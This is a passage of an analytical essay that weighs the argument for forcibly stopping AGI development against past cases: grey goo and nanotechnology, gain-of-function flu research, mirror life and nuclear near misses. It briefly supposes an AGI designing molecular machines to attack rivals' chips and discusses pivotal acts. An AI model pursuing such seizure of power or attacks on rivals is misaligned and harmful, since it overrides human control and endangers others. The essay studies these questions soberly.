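3. A worldwide ban would need a clear line and reliable inspection. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each of them useful, so there is no natural place to stop. Replicators are microscopic, so inspectors could never be sure that no laboratory was hiding them.
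4. Enforcing a ban by war would mean conquering and occupying hostile states with nuclear weapons, then watching the whole world forever. The conqueror would also have to suppress its own research.
5. So the democracies, which he thought were ahead, should stay ahead, develop assemblers cautiously in sealed laboratories, and use the time to build "active shields".

An active shield is an automated system that protects people without threatening anyone. It would recognize and destroy hostile replicators as they appeared, much like an immune system. Drexler's more conventional example was space weapons that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles from either side.

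The first three steps closely resemble Yudkowsky's case that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI. The conclusion differs because Drexler wanted the leader to protect other countries without disarming them. He said the leader should avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory, make its institutions as open as possible, and perhaps offer the Soviet Union a part in the work.

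In the preceding chapter, however, he had expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming military advantage and probably to "ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". The shields would then face only what attackers could prepare in secret, without a rival power's resources. So part of his confidence in the shields came from assuming that somebody had already held the rivals back. He never explained how the leader could do that without threatening the rivals' governments.

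Drexler was also confident because defenders fight on familiar ground with prepared positions, and because a leader whose automated engineers worked a million times faster than people could do a million years of design work in one year. But he had no design for a shield. In 2002 Bostrom still listed as an open question how much harder it is to build a foolproof global immune system than a machine that can survive and reproduce in nature. Bostrom was also more willing than Drexler to support using force against a nation that refused to regulate assemblers.

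### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired (2000). Physicists had once persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In 1999 a colleague told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical, so he went back to Drexler's book and now found some of its safeguards naive. He judged the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years" and expected molecular electronics to be enormously profitable within the decade.

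Joy worried that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would spread because they need no massive research facilities, as The Register (2000) reported. Private companies were developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. He thought destructive uses for nanotechnology were far easier to find than constructive ones, contrary to Drexler's view that defenders would have the advantage.

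*A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* (Dixon, 2000) describes Joy as raising the possibility of voluntary relinquishment, in which people would give up some lines of research altogether. Joy's precedent was the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an awkward choice because the Baruch Plan that grew out of it failed. Relinquishment also faces the difficulty in Drexler's third step, since anyone proposing it has to say which biochemistry to give up and how to check compliance.

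Joy thought the shields were themselves dangerous, because a system spread across the planet to destroy replicators might malfunction and attack living things. A novelist called the idea "seemingly suicidal" in *The Superswarm Option* (Nanotechnology Now, 2004), but admitted that for a long time he could not think of a viable alternative.

### How fast, and how hot?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated limits on "ecophagy", his word for replicators eating the environment. He estimated that they would need about 100 megajoules of energy for each kilogram they converted, and that nearly all of it would end up as heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take some 20 months to finish.

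Faster replicators would be much easier to notice. The blog post *just what we need* quotes Freitas's conclusion that the smallest plausible replicator might copy itself in 100 seconds and consume the biosphere in as little as 10,000 seconds, just under three hours. It would have to release heat about 5,000 times as fast as a replicator that took 20 months. Freitas concluded that the heat would give defenders time to act before the damage became serious.

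A mailing-list message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that an attacker could scatter the replicators as dust over many months, leaving no hot spot to find. By its reading of Freitas's figures, the warming would become noticeable only after the replicators had consumed about a millionth of all living matter. Consuming the rest would take only 20 more doublings, or about five and a half hours at Drexler's rate and about half an hour at Freitas's fastest, if the heat did not slow the replicators down. Freitas's calculation makes a slow accident look manageable, but defenses against a deliberate attack would have to be in place already, and nobody knew how to build them.

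### Would assemblers work at all?

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers would not work. To control a chemical reaction, he said, a machine must control every atom near the place where the bond forms, and there is no room for that many mechanical fingers. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

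Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring whole molecules together without gripping each atom, and he expected machines to do the same. In their final exchange, published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon chips. He argued that assemblers that worked like enzymes could build only the kinds of thing that life builds, and that Drexler had to say what the chemistry was if they worked some other way. Drexler said that dry machines could hold reactive molecules in position and press them together, and pointed to his published calculations.

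Neither Drexler nor Smalley could settle whether such a machine was possible, since nobody had built one or proved it impossible. Smalley showed that the analogy with cells supports much less than Drexler wanted, because cells are evidence only for soft machines that work in water and make biological materials. But his "fingers" were a poor description of Drexler's designs. The dispute still matters for scenarios in which an AGI designs molecular machines to attack rivals' chips.

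Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology in July 2004, after Prince Charles voiced concern about it. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were more worried about nanoparticles, tiny grains of material already in commercial use, and recommended that regulators treat and test them as new chemicals.

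Drexler had by then moved away from free-living replicators. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented as a scientific answer to exaggerated fears of grey goo. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the paper argues that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe, although the laws of physics do not rule out runaway replicators.

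The alternative was a small factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's 1992 design, which would take in a solution of small organic molecules and make a product weighing about a kilogram every hour. The molecules would pass through ten stages of progressively larger machines. If such a factory could build a copy of itself each hour, one would become 1,024 in ten hours, so production could still grow exponentially. But each factory would stop as soon as its owner cut off the power or the chemicals, and it could not survive in the wild.

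This made an accident much less likely, but it did nothing to stop someone from designing a free-living replicator on purpose. Phoenix thought a greater danger was that the factories could produce powerful non-replicating weapons in enormous numbers.

### What a forced stop in 1990 would have achieved

Nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book, and Joy's twenty-year forecast ended in 2020. The grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy found little academic work on atomically precise manufacturing, roughly the current name for the idea, and no consensus on whether it is feasible. Related fields such as DNA nanotechnology are active. So the fear of grey goo has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

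Suppose a powerful state had believed Drexler's warning in 1990, ignored his advice, and stopped the research everywhere by force. Because no line separates nanotechnology from biochemistry, the state would have had to shut down much ordinary science. Drexler opened his book with protein engineering as the first major step toward assemblers. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold. They can now do so for most proteins and can design new ones, and people who made this possible won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A stop in 1990 would have prevented that work and the medicines that came from related research. It would also have been based on the danger of runaway replicators, and Drexler later said that manufacturing did not need replicators of that kind.

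Timing matters a great deal when the remedy is force, so it would not be enough for a defender to reply that Drexler was merely early. (Drexler made the same excuse for Thomas Malthus's 1798 prediction that population would outrun food, saying Malthus was "wrong chiefly about timing and details".) If assemblers arrive in 2040, a stop in 1990 means fifty years of lost benefits, and perhaps a war, before it prevents anything. Waiting would have done little harm and taught people a lot, including that safer designs were available.

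The proliferation argument applies to the first holder of a technology. Nobody had molecular nanotechnology in 1990, so the argument, taken literally, did not call for force then. The failed forecast therefore counts mainly against using force to stop a technology before it exists. It counts less against Critch's third step, which applies only once somebody has a safe AGI and its arrival no longer has to be forecast.

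### Do AGI forecasts deserve the same doubt?

Forecasts about AI have also missed their dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But people forecasting AGI today have evidence that Drexler lacked. He reasoned from calculations and the example of living cells, without even a crude assembler to test. AI systems that write software and help with research are already on sale, and anyone can measure how much each new one improves on the last.

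In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler predicted that replicating assemblers and thinking machines would surpass living things within a few decades. The prediction about thinking machines now looks far better than the one about assemblers, so it would be a mistake to dismiss AGI because nanotechnology was late.

The capabilities of current AI make it more credible that AGI will arrive, but they are weaker evidence about how much harm it would do. They don't show that a careless developer's AGI would kill everyone. People became much less afraid of grey goo when engineers saw that they could have the useful product without the dangerous form of it. Drexler suggested something similar for AI in 2019, arguing that many specialized services could do the work people want from a single general agent. That may be harder to achieve for AI, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to sell systems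 that act on their own for long periods, whereas no manufacturer needs a factory that can survive in the wild.

| Condition | As Drexler saw it in 1986 | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes | Unknown | Nobody has shown that a replicator able to destroy the biosphere can or cannot be built |
| Spread | Yes | No | After forty years there is no assembler for anyone to copy |
| Defense | No, if the leader had time to build shields | Unknown | Waste heat would reveal some attacks, but the shields exist only on paper |
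| Consent | Yes | Unknown | No government has yet had to regulate assemblers, and factories without free-living replicators might be easier to regulate |
| Power | Partly | No | Nobody has held the technology, and a stop in 1990 would have meant occupying nuclear-armed states |
| Cost | No | No | A stop would have sacrificed much of biochemistry to prevent a machine that has not arrived |

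## Are there biological technologies for which the argument looks right?

A defender of the proliferation argument can accept that people should stop some other technologies too, rather than show that AGI is unlike all of them. Two lines of biological research make that answer easier to defend than it sounds. In gain-of-function research, scientists make a germ more dangerous in order to study it. Mirror life, which nobody has yet made, would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research and for any attempt to create a mirror organism.

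### Bird flu in ferrets

*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, defines gain-of-function research as the study of infectious agents or toxins altered to cause disease more readily, spread more easily or infect more kinds of host. Taken literally, this covers a lot of harmless laboratory work. The dispute is about the small part that could produce a germ able to start a pandemic.

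The dispute began in late 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin were preparing to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Both teams altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the teams to leave out important details, then changed its mind after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

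Defenders of the work mainly argued that knowing which genetic changes help a virus spread among mammals would let health agencies look for those changes in samples from farms and patients, and let vaccine makers prepare for the strains that seem most threatening. Anthony Fauci, who then ran the American institute that pays for much of this research, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than in a laboratory, and that the need to stay ahead of that threat could justify an experiment that looked risky.

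In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such work, dismisses this as science fiction. He says that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments, and that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, not H5N1. One wrong guess about which virus comes next doesn't make the knowledge useless, and H5N1 is still a threat, having spread to American dairy cattle by 2024. But a warning sign only helps if it is reliable and somebody acts on it, and experiments in ferrets don't reliably predict what a virus will do in people.

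In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and dozens of other flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of H5N1 work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The flu researchers already had their results, whereas the biologists who paused their work ahead of Asilomar had not yet done the experiments that worried them most.

### The chance of an escape

Viruses have escaped from laboratories. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus at work, and in Beijing it spread to other people and killed one of them. The flu virus that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the early 1950s that it probably came from a frozen sample, through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

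In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of working with a flu virus that is both deadly and transmissible. They used American records of work with dangerous germs to estimate a chance of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year that somebody would become infected. They put the chance that one infection would spread around the world at between 5 and 60 percent. Each laboratory would therefore have a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic in each year of work. Allowing for how many people such a pandemic might kill, they estimated an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Nobody would die in nearly every year, but the figures imply that a pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.4 billion people.

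Fouchier replied in 2015 that these estimates left out the precautions at laboratories like his, where workers wear respirators, get flu vaccinations and handle the animals in sealed cabinets. He calculated a rate of less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic in one laboratory-year | Chance over 100 laboratory-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 0.1% | About 10% |
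| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 0.01% | About 1% |
| Fouchier | Under 1 in 33 billion | Under 1 in 330 million |

The lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is more than three million times Fouchier's. Theirs depends on only four recorded infections, none from an experiment of this kind, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. I find Fouchier's much harder to believe. He multiplied the small chances that each of several safeguards would fail, which is valid only if they fail independently and nobody makes a mistake he hadn't thought of. Around the start of 2014, workers at the CDC contaminated a sample of a milder flu virus with H5N1 without noticing, and shipped it to another laboratory. Workers who don't know that a sample contains H5N1 may see no reason to wear the respirators that would protect them.

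That accident came to light in the same summer as two others at federal laboratories, one involving anthrax and the other forgotten vials of smallpox. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding new studies that might make the viruses behind flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review of any project likely to create an enhanced pandemic germ. The review covered only research that the department might fund, and it examined few projects in its first years.

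### The origin of COVID-19

The first known outbreak of COVID-19 was in Wuhan in December 2019. More than six years later, nobody has established how the virus first reached people. Its closest known relatives live in bats, and it may have come to Wuhan through the trade in wild animals or through research.

Many of the earliest known Covid patients worked at or lived near the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Swabs from the market, sometimes from the same stall, contained genetic traces of the virus and of raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But the animals were gone before anyone tested them, and nobody has found one that carried the virus before the outbreak. Some critics suspect that doctors found cases near the market because they were looking for them there.

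The case that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected bat coronaviruses and experimented on them, sometimes under fairly modest safety precautions. In 2018 it was a partner in a proposal to give such viruses a feature that the COVID-19 virus also has. The American defense research agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead anyway or that the institute had a virus close enough to be the source.

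Advisers to the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned toward an animal origin for COVID-19. They could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not given them viral sequences from early patients or records of the Wuhan laboratories' work and safety. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. The CIA judged in January 2025, also with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely.

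Proof that Covid came from a laboratory accident would show that research can kill millions of people, and it would make estimates as low as Fouchier's very hard to take seriously. It wouldn't by itself show that gain-of-function research was to blame, since a scientist could have caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples in a cave. Proof that the virus came from animals would support Fauci's view that nature is the likelier source of pandemics, but it wouldn't show that laboratories are safe, or that making viruses more dangerous helps anyone prepare. Either way, the survivors could repair the damage. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had killed about 15 million people by the end of 2021, which is about one in 500 people worldwide.

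### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the American government announced a single policy to replace its separate systems for reviewing dangerous research. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a stricter policy within months. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, said at the signing that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might start one. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that the NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virus research.

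The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bars federal money for research that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a germ spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. An independent board must review borderline projects, and scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, as is the development of essential medical products.

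The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the prohibited categories are broad enough to hinder the response to future outbreaks. CIDRAP reports that ASM's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer buildings and better training. Experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) had similar fears. The rules require scientists to judge whether an outcome is reasonably likely before they run the experiment that would test it, and a cautious university may drop useful work to avoid the penalties.

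Agencies had until mid-November to publish detailed guidance and have until January 2027 to write the rules into grants and contracts. The suspension ordered in 2025 continues until they finish. The ban still doesn't cover privately funded research, and according to the policy, covering it will take new legislation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) was still telling its clients this in November. The NIH has also drafted wider safety rules for all biological hazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), they would replace the guidelines on recombinant DNA that date from 1976.

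### Life in the mirror

Many molecules come in left- and right-handed versions, a property called chirality. Like a pair of hands, the two versions have the same parts but are mirror images, and turning one won't make it match the other. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. Enzymes, the proteins that carry out a cell's chemistry, usually fit only one version of a molecule, as do many of the receptors the immune system uses to recognize invaders.

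A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. On its own, it should work as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied, provided its food had no handedness or the right handedness. Evolution cannot produce one, because every molecule would have to switch at once, so the only likely source is a laboratory. Chemists already make mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA, and biologists are learning to assemble ordinary cells from lifeless parts. Someone who could do both might be able to build a mirror bacterium.

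*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Science* by 38 researchers, explains why this could be disastrous. Bacteria regularly get through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them, but it might not detect mirror bacteria. In experiments, the immune system has trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments it needs for recognition, and these proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. If mirror bacteria multiplied unchecked inside the body, they might kill their host. Because they would not depend on any feature of a particular species, they could threaten an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

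Mirror bacteria might also do well outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. The paper's authors could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. McCarty and Moorhouse say in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the technical report published with the paper warns of severe ecological disruption and the extinction of vulnerable species.

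Containment would not work permanently. Scientists could design the bacteria to need a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and someone else could remove the safeguard or use the same method to make bacteria that lack it. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could spread them over the whole planet. These bacteria are more alarming than recombinant DNA was, because no later stage of the technology makes the danger easier to manage.

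### How its supporters changed their minds

The warning predates the paper. In *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* that said mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" and that anyone planning to make it should think this through first. Few people did, and in February 2019, when about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest projects for the National Science Foundation, mirror bacteria were among their favorites. That year the foundation made two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to design and build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

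Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that nobody at the Virginia meeting was an expert on immunity or infectious disease. At about the same time, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the risk with money from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked other specialists and got no reassurance. By late 2023 a larger group was trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. One member, Kate Adamala, had shared one of the 2019 grants. Another, John Glass, had spent much of the past 20 years on synthetic cells and said he began to feel ill as the arguments for the threat held up.

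These conversions carry some weight because Adamala and Glass were arguing against their own research. But one important backer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), paid for Esvelt's early work and helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that Smith leads and that asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. This shared funding is a reason for critics outside the circle to examine the evidence, and some have.

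### The critics of the warning

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and a broad moratorium would be premature. He wants to build a mirror ribosome because it might make protein medicines more efficiently than chemists can. In a commentary described by Smithsonian Magazine, he also suggested that mirror-image research might yield enzymes that break down plastic. He accepts that some mirror molecules might be toxic or become pollutants, so he would prefer general rules for all such substances.

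Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, doubts the danger of mirror bacteria. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that they would compete badly with ordinary bacteria and that the alarm is premature. He ranks the threat to humanity at "about position 382 on my list". Other skeptics point out that some sugars already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even on germs, and that the immune system can recognize both.

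Food is another obstacle, because much of what bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for a mirror cell. Even The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, which favors controls, concedes that mirror bacteria would start at a disadvantage for this reason. Adamala and her co-authors reply that many environments contain enough food without handedness, and that engineers could widen the bacteria's diet. They may be right about a well-designed strain, but the shortage of usable food still makes the first fragile cell that somebody builds less likely to cause a disaster.

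Experts could settle part of this dispute without creating a living mirror organism, by exposing immune cells or animals to mirror molecules and measuring the response, as Adamala and colleagues themselves propose. But nobody can test how a mirror bacterium spreads in soil or sea without first creating one, which is the step the test is supposed to show is safe. Fears about recombinant bacteria were easier to test. When biologists worried that the bacteria would cause tumors, they could feed them to mice in a sealed room and check.

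Adamala and her co-authors would not restrict most mirror molecules or most work with synthetic cells. They would forbid research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium, keep anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and consider monitoring sales of the ingredients. According to Drexler, nanotechnology had no comparable stopping point. Mirror biology has several candidates, though scientists disagree about which to choose. Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, which Zhu is trying to build. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Ellington said at the September 2025 workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line, despite his doubts about the danger. Other speakers thought significant evidence about the threat was still missing.

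### What governments and funders have done

UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The Sloan Foundation and other philanthropic funders have said they won't pay for research that leads to one. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General published a brief on the risks. *Mirror-image life*, an encyclopedia article, reports that these advisers called for an international forum to define red lines, and that experts convened by the British government also favored prevention. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The Danger of Mirror Life") describes a conference in Singapore on September 28, 2026, and adds that British advisers saw uncertainty in both directions, since the reversed molecules that hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells.

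The American ban on federal funding for mirror organisms rests on two one-line footnotes in the July 2026 policy, which classify creating them as a way of making a biological agent more harmful. The ban followed the *Science* paper by about 19 months. Gain-of-function research continued for more than 14 years between the ferret experiments and the same policy.

Part of the difference is that the feared harm from mirror life was greater, since it included the death of forests, which an escaped flu virus would not cause. But gain-of-function research also had more defenders. When the ferret results appeared, it already had established laboratories, government sponsors and scientists whose careers depended on it, and its defenders could point to vaccines and surveillance as benefits. Mirror life research had only a few grants and some hoped-for benefits. Mirror molecules for drugs could be made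 in other ways, so researchers could give up the bacteria without losing much.

It is also easy to give up something that nobody can make yet. Two members of the group behind the paper, writing for Think Global Health, expect that mirror bacteria could be feasible within 10 to 30 years. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that the geneticist George Church, who signed the paper, has said that someone mischievous enough could start from what scientists have already published. If a mirror cell becomes feasible and a company expects to profit from it, the present agreement will be much harder to maintain. AGI resembles gain-of-function research in this respect, but has far more money behind it.

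### Stopping research without attacking anyone

Nobody prominent in either debate has proposed sabotaging a laboratory or going to war. This is most striking for mirror life, because the experts who fear it use reasoning much like the proliferation argument. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) aims to prevent its creation "by anyone, anywhere". RAND's researchers expect that once one mirror organism existed, knowledge of how to make others could spread fast and the harm could not then be contained. Yet their recommended strategy, summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, begins with persuading China and other scientific powers to hold back together. They reject secrecy and think a plan confined to American allies could provoke the race it was meant to avoid. They do mention "deterrence tools", but alongside monitoring and verification.

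| Condition | Gain-of-function research | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Partly: an escape might kill a billion people, but most would survive | Possibly: the feared damage is irreversible, but experts disagree about how likely it is |
| Spread | Yes: researchers have published the methods, and many laboratories could use them | Probably, once anyone has built a mirror bacterium |
| Defense | Partly: containment and vaccines help, often too late | Probably: nobody could treat the whole biosphere |
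| Consent | Partly: pauses and funding rules work, but miss private and some foreign research | No, so far: researchers and funders are holding back voluntarily |
| Power | No: an enhanced virus gives its maker no means of stopping others | No: a mirror bacterium would be the danger, not a means of preventing it |
| Cost | No: an attack could start a war or release the virus | Unclear: little would be lost by stopping, so it depends on the harm done by force |

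Nobody can argue that they must build a mirror bacterium first to protect everyone else from mirror bacteria, because whoever built the first one would cause the emergency. A defender of the proliferation argument makes a similar argument about AGI, because a safe AGI would supposedly be both powerful and obedient. The mirror bacteria example therefore supports stopping a technology before it exists, which is closer to Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide shutdown than to a pivotal act.

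The decision rule also shows why a ban on mirror life is so much easier to justify than an attack. In the earlier invented example, force was worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 3 percent. Suppose the loss is the same here, and stopping the technology again removes half the risk. If giving up mirror bacteria loses 1 unit of benefit and enforcing a legal ban takes away another 1, the ban is worthwhile at any risk above 0.04 percent. An attack that does 50 units of harm is worthwhile only if the risk that remains after law and persuasion have had their effect is above about 1 percent. An attack that leads to a war doing 5,000 units of harm is not worthwhile at any level of risk.

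Esvelt told Ornes that the risk of losing the whole future is not worth any small fraction of the economy. As a general rule, this would forbid far too much, just as treating the loss as infinite would. The case against mirror life doesn't depend on that rule, because the benefits are so small that an ordinary comparison of risks and benefits is enough.

Suppose, though, that one government ignored every appeal and was about to finish a mirror bacterium, and that experiments had by then removed most of the doubt about the danger. I think many people would accept an attack on the laboratory if it could succeed without releasing anything or starting a major war. This helps the defender of the proliferation argument, because it means that forcibly stopping a technology is not always absurd. But the attackers would be governments with strong evidence about one known project, acting after negotiations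 had failed. That is different from the first company to own a technology attacking every laboratory that might someday build the same thing.

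## Did earlier technologies prove safe, or has catastrophe only been postponed?

Critics who compare AGI with reactors or gene splicing assume that people were right not to stop those technologies by force. A defender of the proliferation argument can reply that it is too early to tell. If a technology could still cause a catastrophe, the absence of one so far doesn't show that it was wise not to stop it.

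Bostrom takes this view of invention in general and credits luck for civilization's survival so far. Some of that luck lay in nature, since bomb-grade material happens to be hard to make. That difficulty will keep protecting people unless someone finds a much easier method. But people also had to be lucky in how they handled the bombs they built, which numbered about 70,000 at the peak of the Cold War, and they need that luck again every year.

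### Two nuclear near misses

On October 1, 1962, four Soviet submarines left their base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, the US Navy didn't know about the torpedoes. The captains had oral instructions to use them if an American attack broke open the hull. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to signal the submarines to surface. The US government had described this signal to the Soviet government, but the captains later said the message never reached them.

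On October 27, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were hunting one of the four Soviet submarines, B-59, whose batteries were running out. The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, who led its radio intercept team, and appears in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

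Accounts differ about when this happened. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, summarized by the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky mistook the American planes and searchlights for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. While a signaling officer blocked the narrow stairway down, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signaling and calmed Savitsky. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

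Ketov was not on board. Arkhipov was, but in his only public account, from 1997, he mentioned neither the nuclear torpedo nor his own part in the decision. Peace News, an antiwar publication, argues that Orlov is broadly supported by two other officers from B-59, who also remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared and then changing his mind. The evidence that Savitsky came close to using it is fairly good, but it doesn't establish the popular story that Arkhipov alone saved the world. Nobody knows how President Kennedy would have responded to a nuclear attack on a warship.

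The second case is from the night of September 26, 1983, when Soviet satellites reported several missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. Many retellings credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains why that is doubtful. The Soviet procedure, as he reconstructs it, had several stages:

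1. The early-warning system raised an alarm, and higher command centers evaluated it.
2. The General Staff connected the country's political and military leaders in a conference call.
3. If the leaders agreed, they issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
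5. The leaders then decided whether to launch.

A false alarm might have reached the third stage but should have gone no further, because no explosions would have followed. Chatham House, a London policy institute, makes the more modest claim that Petrov calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) also praises his decision, since he couldn't know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm.

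Podvig is persuasive about the procedure, but people in a crisis don't always follow procedures, and he acknowledges that few documents about Soviet accidents are available. The margin for error may also be smaller now. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that missiles are on their way, before any explode.

Historians draw opposite lessons from the longer list of incidents. Chatham House concludes that the world has been lucky, and that people who disobeyed protocol sometimes prevented disaster. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge were careful, with rare exceptions. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

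Counting incidents can't settle this disagreement, because a count doesn't show how likely each incident was to lead to war. The world had a 35 percent chance of getting through ten incidents if each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to war, but a 99 percent chance if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance. The political scientist Andrew Bennett adds that any public list of close calls is biased and incomplete, because governments keep some of the records secret. He thinks a fuller list could still help set a lower bound on the risk.

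### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose the chance of nuclear war, *p*, is the same every year, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is then (1 − *p*)^81.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
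|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 0.67 | 39% |
| 1% | 0.44 | 63% |
| 2% | 0.19 | 87% |
| 5% | 0.016 | 99% |

An annual risk of 5 percent is very hard to reconcile with the record. At any steady risk above about 3.6 percent, the world would have had less than a 5 percent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war, so statisticians would call 3.6 percent the 95 percent upper bound. (A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.7 percent.)

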